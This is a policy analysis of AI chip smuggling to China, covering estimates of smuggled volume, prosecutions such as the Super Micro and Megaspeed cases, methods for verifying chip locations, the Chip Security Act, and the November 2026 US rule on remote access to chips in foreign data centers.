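The two halves of Epoch AI's estimate gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Their closeness is limited reassurance, because both halves rely on the same kind of press report and some cases appear in both. Epoch AI also averaged the two, which it acknowledges narrows the range. The combined low end of 290,000 is higher than the low end of either half (180,000 and 230,000). If the press reports are wrong in the same direction in both halves, the range should be wider than the published one.

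| Estimate | Year | Chips smuggled (median) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

The agreement in this table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the three estimates are not independent. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS number for 2024 and projected it forward. Epoch AI modeled the resale half of its estimate on CNAS's method. Erich Grunewald, who built the CNAS model with Tim Fist, has since commented on Epoch AI's work.

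### The gap in the trade statistics

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gave a much higher figure in November 2026, writing that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity had ended up in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated the figure on December 4 and set out some of the public evidence for it.

Their argument starts from customs data, in which China reports importing about 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, which is that China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. If a server made in Taiwan is shipped to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan.

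The gap shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but not that they contain restricted chips. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China without a license. Some AI chips in the gap could also be legal, because licensed H200s from Taiwan stop in the United States for testing on their way to China.

Nanos and colleagues use prices to answer the point about ordinary servers. The Malaysian and Indonesian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and the average rose sharply in 2026. They attribute this price to AI chips. It is far too high for a single chip but plausible for a server with eight. Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case imply about $31,000 a chip, or $250,000 for eight. Ordinary servers cost much less, so the price is good evidence that AI hardware makes up a large part of this trade by value. It is weaker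 evidence about the number of chips, because a few rack-sized systems at millions of dollars each would raise the average even if most of the units were cheap servers.

SemiAnalysis also says that factories ship far more AI chips than it can find in data centers outside China. The rest could have been smuggled, or they could be in warehouses or in data centers that SemiAnalysis has missed. Outsiders can't easily tell, because SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data to subscribers. Selling data gives it a commercial reason to publish striking numbers, but also a reason to get them right, because customers who know the industry could spot errors. Its confidence is a little hard to trust, because it calls the public trade statistics "infallible" shortly before explaining that mismatches in them are normal.

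### Converting gigawatts to chips

Estimating how many chips 1.5 gigawatts could power requires assumptions about how much power each chip needs. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double the power needed per chip.

| If the 1.5 gigawatts were | Power per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H100s | 1.4 kW | 1.07 million | 1.07 million |
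| Half H100s, half B200s | 1.7 kW (average) | 880,000 | 1.5 million |
| All B200s | 2.0 kW | 750,000 | 1.9 million |

The even mix is probably closest to the truth, since Epoch AI assumed about the same mix for 2025. It would put SemiAnalysis's figure near the top of Epoch AI's range, but the two figures cover different periods. Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 physical chips by the end of 2025. Reaching 880,000 by November 2026 would have required a large but not absurd increase in smuggling, from 280,000 chips in all of 2025 to about 410,000 in the next 11 months.

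Trade statistics provide a rough check. SemiAnalysis estimates that they show about $11 billion or more in suspicious trade in 2026. If all of that were eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, it would be about 220,000 chips. SemiAnalysis thinks even more chips reach China through the United States, which could account for the rest.

All this assumes that SemiAnalysis meant the power of whole data centers. If it meant the chips alone, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, and the two estimates would be very hard to reconcile.

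### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men linked to Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who was a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

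According to the Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The servers then went to China in unmarked boxes, with false paperwork to hide the diversion, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

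The defendants allegedly filled Company-1's warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors. Prosecutors claim that cameras caught Sun and another man using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummy servers (Fortune, 2026).

The amount smuggled is easy to overstate. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, but prosecutors have quantified only part of what went to China, about $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. At $31,000 a chip, that is about 16,000 chips in three weeks. Prosecutors also say that most of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

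Those three weeks began shortly after the government told Nvidia to stop selling the H20 to China without a license, and ended around the date companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. Nobody has shown that either event caused the rush, but Chinese buyers had just lost a legal supply and could expect smuggling to get harder.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore with data centers in Malaysia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, according to a joint statement that Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026) issued on November 17. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

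Press reports quoted by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 through November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for. The import count includes the five months after Nvidia stopped sales, but it doesn't show how many chips arrived in that period. The missing chips were not necessarily smuggled, since some could have been in storage or on their way to another site. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

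The joint statement announced no charges over Megaspeed. Three weeks later, on December 8, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the Super Micro indictment. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses a Chinese citizen, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, of working with Liaw and Chang to send servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the servers were for. Prosecutors say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed is not a defendant. Liaw is awaiting trial, while Shao and Chang are fugitives.

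The new charges complicate Epoch AI's estimate. Super Micro and Megaspeed together make up about 90 percent of its case total, and it added them as separate cases with different suppliers. If some of Megaspeed's missing chips came in Super Micro servers, Epoch AI may have counted them twice. It may also have missed chips in servers that Shao ordered under other names, since those servers may never have shown up in Megaspeed's imports.

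### BIS's resources and the penalties so far

BIS has little money to enforce the controls. CNAS put its budget at $191 million in 2025, and only about $55 million a year went to enforcing export controls. Smugglers probably made more than twice that in profit from just three cases reported in the press. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for fiscal 2026 and $450 million for fiscal 2027. Even the larger request is less than the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in those three weeks of 2025. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) argues that $450 million would still not be enough, and that BIS also suffers from outdated technology.

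More money would not solve everything. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but it usually needs the local government's help to see the reseller's records or visit its warehouse. Even with that help, criminal cases take time, and a smuggler can move many servers in the meantime. In the Megaspeed case, BIS noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and had made a site visit with Singapore's help by June 2025, but the first related charges came a year and a half after that visit.

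The government's record is better than it used to be. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, 17 people had been charged in six investigations of chip smuggling under the second Trump administration. In October 2026 agents arrested a California businessman whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). But so far the biggest cases are only allegations. The Hao Global case, one of the few entries in Epoch AI's list that rests on a plea deal, involves 1,776 H100s.

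The joint statement claimed an eighteen-fold increase in fines compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers export cases of every kind, not just chips, and the two departments gave no dollar amounts. CNAS argued in 2025 that each of several smuggling cases from 2024 could have brought a penalty of more than $200 million, so a bigger enforcement budget would pay for itself. This may be optimistic, because a shell company can close before BIS collects anything. BIS is more likely to collect large fines from American manufacturers and distributors, which have assets in the United States and can't disappear.

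### Nvidia's position

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He argues that Nvidia can't see far enough down the chain of sales to prevent smuggling. He has blamed leaks from the "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

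This argument has some merit. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, which sell to resellers, which may sell to other resellers. If a reseller later diverts the chips, US law doesn't hold Nvidia responsible unless Nvidia has "knowledge" of the diversion.

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, also told the committee that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China", and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. This denial covers only belief, whereas the knowledge standard also covers warning signs that a seller ignored. Nobody has charged Nvidia with ignoring any. Nvidia did stop selling to Megaspeed, but only after Commerce had asked for its records about a month earlier.

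Nvidia has since hired a chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls, and built software to help detect smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues report that after the November 2026 rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. If so, Nvidia can do a good deal about diversion when it has to, though this means refusing honest customers along with dishonest ones.

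### Do the leaks make the controls pointless?

Defenders of the controls reply that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. As Avellar and Grunewald say of inspections and other checks, a measure can be worth having even if it only makes evasion more expensive. There is some evidence that the controls do this. In Epoch AI's list, one seller's servers were worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price and sold for $103 million. Another's were worth $180 million and sold for $230 million. A Chinese lab that pays such a markup gets fewer chips for its money.

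The evidence on price is mixed. CNAS cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. That suggests smuggled chips were not very scarce, although cheap electricity or half-empty data centers might also explain the lower prices.

The argument about scale is stronger. Epoch AI's central estimate comes to about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about as much as one American company, xAI, had at the time. Smugglers have to split orders, forge papers and find new fronts when old ones fail, which is hard to do for a million chips. Chinese companies' purchases of the H20 give some idea of what they would buy if they could. The $18 billion they spent on it would have bought about 720,000 H100s at $25,000 each, a typical price in Epoch AI's cases. They got less than a third of that computing power, though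 this comparison leaves out the H20's fast memory.

On these figures, smuggling up to the end of 2025 made the controls much weaker but not pointless. They are harder to defend if SemiAnalysis is right about 2026. SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts would be near the top of Epoch AI's range, assuming an even mix of chips. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would have made up most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

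## Can regulators verify where chips are and who uses them?

Regulators mostly can't verify either yet. Whether a sale is legal depends on where the chip ends up and who uses it, but BIS often knows neither after the sale. Ansari argued in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the controls depend on someone checking on buyers after a sale and noticing chips leaving through third countries, but provide no way to do so. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress wrote in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips go after the first export.

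Better checks are possible, and Congress is close to requiring some of them. One of the cheapest checks measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a server. It would probably expose a company that bought thousands of chips and sent them to China, but it wouldn't show who is using a chip that hasn't moved.

### What BIS can see after a sale

BIS finds diversion through trade and license records, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations, and visits to foreign buyers, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers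 might divert.

BIS doesn't have a list of where the chips are. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can tell from license applications and export filings what a company has received over time, but not what it still has. Data centers that BIS has approved in advance must keep inventories and report twice a year. Other buyers don't have to, so an inspector visiting a data center in Malaysia may not know which chips should be there.

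Avellar and Grunewald assessed ten methods that they think the government could introduce within about a year.

| Method | What it shows | Who would do it | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Whether the paperwork traces a chip to its declared destination | Exporter, private auditor or BIS | Low |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building that day | Auditor or BIS | High |
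| Inspection by fixed camera | Which chips are in view | Auditor or BIS | Medium |
| Video walkthrough | Which chips the staff can show on request | Auditor or BIS | Medium |
| Random return requests | Whether the owner can still produce a particular chip | BIS or auditor picks the chip, owner ships it | High |
| Delay-based location check | How far a running chip can be from a known server | Chipmaker builds it, exporter or user runs it | High |
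| Enhanced customer checks | Who owns and runs the buyer | Exporter, auditor or screening service | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Whether the exporter did its checks properly | Auditor, with review by BIS | Medium |
| Line-of-business checks | Whether the declared use fits the customer's business | Auditor | Low |
| Audits of computing capacity | How much computing a cloud company supplied to each customer | Cloud company reports to auditor or BIS | Medium |

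A high rating means a method is hard to evade even for a well-funded buyer with links to a foreign state. A sophisticated smuggler could evade a method rated medium, and a moderately well-funded one could evade a method rated low. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgment and did not test the methods.

### Inspections, cameras and recalls

In a document check, auditors trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts. Smugglers can forge all of these. Many chips also pass through small resellers abroad, whose records American auditors may never see. The method works best for confirming that an American company isn't selling directly to a banned customer.

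On-site inspectors compare the serial numbers on the machines with BIS's records. The high rating seems generous, given the relabeled dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald answer that inspectors should also test that the machines work and check the labels for signs of tampering. They would reserve inspections for risky sales because inspections are expensive.

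Video is cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate a convincing live feed. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Nuclear inspectors have long used sealed cameras to monitor declared material, but in the 1980s they concentrated on declared sites in Iraq and missed a secret weapons program. A camera in a declared data center likewise can't show chips in an undeclared one.

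Under random return requests, BIS would pick chips by serial number and give their owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Suppose a company bought 10,000 chips and sent half of them to China. If BIS asked for ten at random, the chance that the company still had all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. Small diversions are harder to catch. If only 5 percent of the chips were missing, the company would still have all ten about 60 percent of the time, and BIS would need to request 59 chips for a 95 percent chance of picking a missing one.

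Data centers already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more for inspection would not disrupt them much. But BIS would first need a registry of serial numbers and owners, and embassy staff would have to learn to spot falsely labeled chips. CSET concluded that "mail-in inspections", which work in much the same way, aren't secure enough, and neither is video. Of the methods it reviewed, only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four of its criteria (verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable).

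### Timing a signal

In a delay-based check, a server at a known address sends the chip a message. The chip proves its identity in its reply, using a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the exchange. A signal in fiber-optic cable covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China, because even the southern tip of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. The chip could still be in Singapore, in Malaysia or as far away as Jakarta.

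The same result from a server in Hanoi would not rule out China, because Shenzhen is about 860 km away and the Chinese border is less than 150 km away. The reply would have to arrive within little more than a millisecond to show that the chip was still in Vietnam, so the choice of server sites matters a great deal.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply that slow could come from anywhere within 3,000 km, so the test could not rule out that the chip had been moved to Shenzhen. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply helps, as does using several servers and finding where their ranges overlap. CSET estimated that a worldwide network would need between 39 and 500 servers, according to the R Street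 Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026).

GPS is far more precise than delay-based checks, but smugglers could fake it more easily, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for such checks. For export controls, a chip's country usually matters more than its exact address.

The method works only on chips that are running and connected to the internet, so it can't detect a chip in a crate or a warehouse. A smuggler who has moved a chip to China can keep it from ever responding. BIS would then have to treat a missing response as the warning sign, which works only if BIS knows the chip exists and the owner has a duty to check in. Honest owners' chips also stop responding when they break or sit in storage. Still, if a company claimed to be running 5,000 chips and could get only 500 of them to respond, BIS would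 have reason to ask why, and the company could not use dummy servers to respond for the rest.

Smugglers can also slow a chip's replies to the test to obscure its location, but this only makes the chip look farther away. An unusually fast private line can make a chip look closer than it would over the ordinary internet, but it can't exceed the speed limit for signals in fiber. Smugglers could also try to take over a server or extract a chip's secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their method was up to 100 percent accurate, but only in small tests.

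Cost is a weak objection to delay-based checks. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Even $12.5 million is less than a quarter of what BIS spends on export enforcement, and the chipmakers would presumably pay it. Physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in the more than 10 million scenarios CSET simulated. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in the method and would keep inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

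### Who is using the chips

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location reveals little by itself. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is true, which is why Avellar and Grunewald also cover checks on customers.

Under enhanced customer checks, exporters would collect the names of a risky buyer's owners and executives and compare them with the government's lists of restricted companies and people. Commercial services can automate much of this, but their databases may not include a well-hidden owner. Checks made before the sale also can't reveal what the buyer does afterwards. Separate audits would confirm that exporters had done the checks. If the rules applied only to customers above a certain size, an exporter could leave a problematic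 customer out of its reports, so BIS would have to compare those reports with shipping records.

Line-of-business checks test whether a customer's declared use makes sense for its business. A small biology lab that wants an unusual amount of computing power might deserve a closer look. The checks have a low rating because a front company in the right line of business would pass them easily.

Audits of computing capacity go further. A cloud company would work out how much computing each customer had used:

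total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak actually used × seconds × number of chips

A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and uses 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed performs about 10^24 operations. Estimates like this would help BIS enforce a limit on how much computing a customer could rent, but they wouldn't show what the customer used it for. A customer could also split its work among several cloud companies, which would have to share information about their customers to detect this. Some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons research, may not need enough computing power to stand out.

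These audits are the most intrusive of the customer checks because they expose billing records and usage logs. A delay-based check reveals much less, because it only places a chip within a circle 1,000 km wide, which gives BIS less information than the delivery address on an invoice.

### Private auditors

BIS has too few people to do much of this verification itself. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that the bureau accredit private auditors, who would inspect data centers and review customer checks using a standard report. No such system exists yet.

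Auditors with local knowledge could read foreign business records more easily than an official in Washington. An auditor hired by an exporter, however, might overlook violations in order to be hired again. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors itself and dropping those who miss violations.

Auditors also need the right to enter the building. BIS can require access as a condition of an export license, but the 400 chips sold to the German reseller needed no license, so BIS could not impose that condition. A law covering every exported AI chip would solve this.

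### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would be that kind of law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the original version would also have made exporters report credible evidence of diversion, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026.

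The bill is now part of the annual defense bill, along with a bill that would block sales of chips like Nvidia's newer Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months and another on chipmaking equipment. A senior House Republican released the text on December 8, and the House could vote that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Congress was on track to pass the measures within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

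The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips that companies export, reexport or transfer abroad. Commerce could choose delay-based checks, on-site audits or company statements, so the law could produce anything from a serious tracking system to a signed statement that adds little to what exporters already collect. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

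The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives apparently disagreed in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has no written record of this, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

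Nvidia's own products support him, though. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country they are in. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is also developing a delay-based check that uses its own servers, starting with Blackwell chips, and that a rudimentary version already works on the H100. It is still fair to call a worldwide system untested against determined smugglers, but it is hard to defend calling one infeasible.

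The software was optional when Nvidia announced it, and a smuggler would be unlikely to opt in. On December 2, 2026, Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers. That would be a real improvement, but Nvidia would be policing its own buyers and loses money whenever it cuts one off, so BIS or an outside auditor would need to see the results.

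### The backdoor dispute

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. A *backdoor* is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to get into a device or control it. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. The summons shows how easily a government can use a tracking requirement to cast doubt on American products, though it isn't evidence that the H20 was unsafe, because China has its own reasons to steer companies away from American chips.

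John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, warned in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that requiring tracking could backfire if the goal is to keep America ahead in AI. Buyers outside China might also wonder what else the tracking software does.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as *requiring* features that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or a block on using it in certain places. A chipmaker could still add such a feature voluntarily, and a foreign buyer might worry that the US government would pressure chipmakers to do so.

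A chip proves its identity using a protected area separate from the computer's main operating system. The R Street Institute argues that connecting this area to a tracking network would give attackers a new way in and defeat the purpose of protecting it. Attackers could also overwhelm the tracking servers with traffic.

The first risk is real, because a flaw in software that runs on every exported chip could expose many customers at once. But R Street probably overstates it. The protected area already exists partly to prove the chip's identity to outsiders, and Avellar and Grunewald would give the tracking software only a limited connection to the rest of the chip. An attack on the servers would be less serious, because the chips would have no kill switch and would keep working, though BIS could be unable to confirm their locations for a while.

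Outside review could reassure some buyers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a more ambitious device that could enforce international agreements on AI. They suggest open designs that experts from several countries review together, with a justification for each choice, but concede that very suspicious governments might accept only a design they had helped create from scratch. Publishing Nvidia's tracking software might well satisfy a data center in Malaysia, but it probably wouldn't satisfy China.

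Supporters also argue that tracking could help American sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that without it, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions that push buyers toward Chinese chips and looser ones that let smugglers through. Honest data centers in the four Southeast Asian countries where Nvidia reportedly halted AI server shipments would have good reason to accept a location check if it restarted those shipments, but much less if BIS kept the same restrictions.

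## Can renting chips in foreign data centers be controlled?

So far, renting chips in foreign data centers can be only partly controlled. A location check can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not that its user is in Beijing. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent that chip without anyone needing a license. The November 2026 rule will probably make big rentals from well-known operators much harder, and it has already worried those operators' banks. But it controls the chips and not the renting itself, so it leaves gaps, including a large one inside the United States.

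### Why renting was not an export

BIS controls items, meaning goods, software and technology, and it can require a license to send them abroad or transfer them there. A customer who rents computing power sends data and instructions to the data center and gets back results, but receives no item. In its January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that selling computing capacity this way fell outside the EAR. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that BIS took much the same view of programs running on a server in the United States. A foreign customer could use one remotely as long as it couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

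This made sense when a typical customer wanted to host a website or render a film. It makes less sense for AI, because a customer can train a model on rented chips, download the weights and run them on whatever chips it owns. For training, renting 1,000 H100s for three months is almost as good as owning them for that time.

Renting chips is still not quite the same as owning them. The chips stay outside China, the customer has to give them back, and the operator can cut the customer off at any time.

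### How Chinese companies came to rent in Southeast Asia

The October 2022 rule stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips, and from November 2023 their foreign units couldn't buy them without a license either. Renting was the main legal option left, and nearby Southeast Asia was building data centers quickly.

Speakers on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an episode about the AI Diffusion Rule, thought that much of the region's new capacity was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. They suspected that even Microsoft and Oracle were building some of their capacity for such customers. One speaker, Jimmy Goodrich, called it a red flag that YTL Power, a Malaysian company, was hosting a big Nvidia cluster across the street from a data center run by GDS, a Chinese operator. The location doesn't prove that a Chinese company was using the cluster, though, and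 renting it would have been legal anyway.

Banks financed much of the construction. Data center loans in Southeast Asia grew from almost nothing to $49 billion in about two years, according to *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网 that attributes the growth to Chinese demand for computing power. The Chinese share of this lending is uncertain. A Taiwanese report, *美晶片禁令衝擊亞洲數據中心 花旗與大華銀行嚴審放貸* (方, 2026), puts loans involving Chinese operators or tenants at only $3.6 billion out of $48 billion. But its totals are hard to trust, because it also says that data center borrowers in the whole Asia-Pacific region raised just $3.69 billion in 2026, barely more than one loan it describes.

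### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control chip rentals directly. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the bill would add remote access, defined as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item's. BIS would still have to write rules on which customers need a license, for which chips and above what amount, because the bill would not ban any rentals on its own.

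Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate never passed it. Nanos and colleagues listed the new bill as still pending on December 4, 2026.

The House vote suggests that BIS may not already have had full power over remote access, since Congress would not need to add a power the agency had. BIS still issued its own rule ten months later, without waiting for the Senate.

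### What the November 2026 rule requires

The main provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a license if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. According to Morrison Foerster, computing power is significant if the chips serving those customers total more than 12,000,000 TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial a Chinese company's foreign unit faces if it tries to buy the same chips.

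Suppose an operator in Tokyo orders 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers. The seller needs no license, and if it has no reason to expect Chinese tenants, it has done nothing wrong. A year later the operator offers Alibaba the use of 800 of the chips. Their combined TPP is 800 × 15,832, or about 12.7 million, so the operator now needs a license. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. The same requirement applies to a company that bought the chips secondhand.

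BIS adds together *linked data centers*, which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The operator therefore can't get around the limit by putting 400 of the chips in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka if the two sites are linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to keep their computing for Chinese customers separate.

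Some operators were already over the limit when BIS published the rule. BIS gives them 90 days from November 19, 2026 (until February 17, 2027) to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or products to show a user, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption matters a lot to ByteDance, whose business depends on these systems.

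Under a separate provision, sellers now need a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is too high. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Some shipments already on their way got a 30-day grace period.

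The two requirements combine as follows, assuming that the seller knows the plan:

| Deal | License needed? |
|---|---|
| 700 H100s go to a Japanese operator that will rent them to Alibaba | No (11.1 million TPP) |
| 800 H100s go to the same operator for the same purpose | Yes (12.7 million TPP) |
| 800 H100s go to a Malaysian operator for Malaysian hospitals | Yes, because of the destination |
| 800 H100s go to Microsoft in Malaysia for European customers | No, but the exporter must file reports |
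| 800 H100s go to Microsoft in Malaysia to rent to Alibaba | Yes, because of the customer |
| 800 H100s stay in Texas, where the owner rents them to Alibaba | No |

The Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers has a fair complaint, since Microsoft can get chips by completing some paperwork. The US government has good reason to trust Microsoft more, because it can subpoena and fine Microsoft far more easily than a Malaysian company, but this treatment also benefits American cloud companies.

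### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

With a TPP of 15,832 per chip, the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center can rent up to 757 H100s (about 95 servers with eight chips each) to Chinese customers without a license.

Nvidia now sells most of its newest chips in racks of 72. It advertises its GB200 NVL72 rack at 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 360,000 trillion without. The figure without sparsity gives the rack a TPP of 2,880,000 (360,000 × 8). The later GB300 NVL72 has its highest TPP at 4-bit precision, where it performs 1,080,000 trillion operations per second without sparsity, giving a TPP of 4,320,000 (1,080,000 × 4).

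| System | TPP | Number that fits under 12 million | Number that exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,880,000 | 4 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 4,320,000 | 2 | 3 |

Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, comes to about 10.1 million using its advertised 4-bit speed for training and 14.4 million using the higher speed Nvidia gives for running models. A single rack could therefore be over the limit, depending on which speed BIS counts. BIS will probably have to raise the limit eventually, or the control will cover almost any AI rental to a Chinese company.

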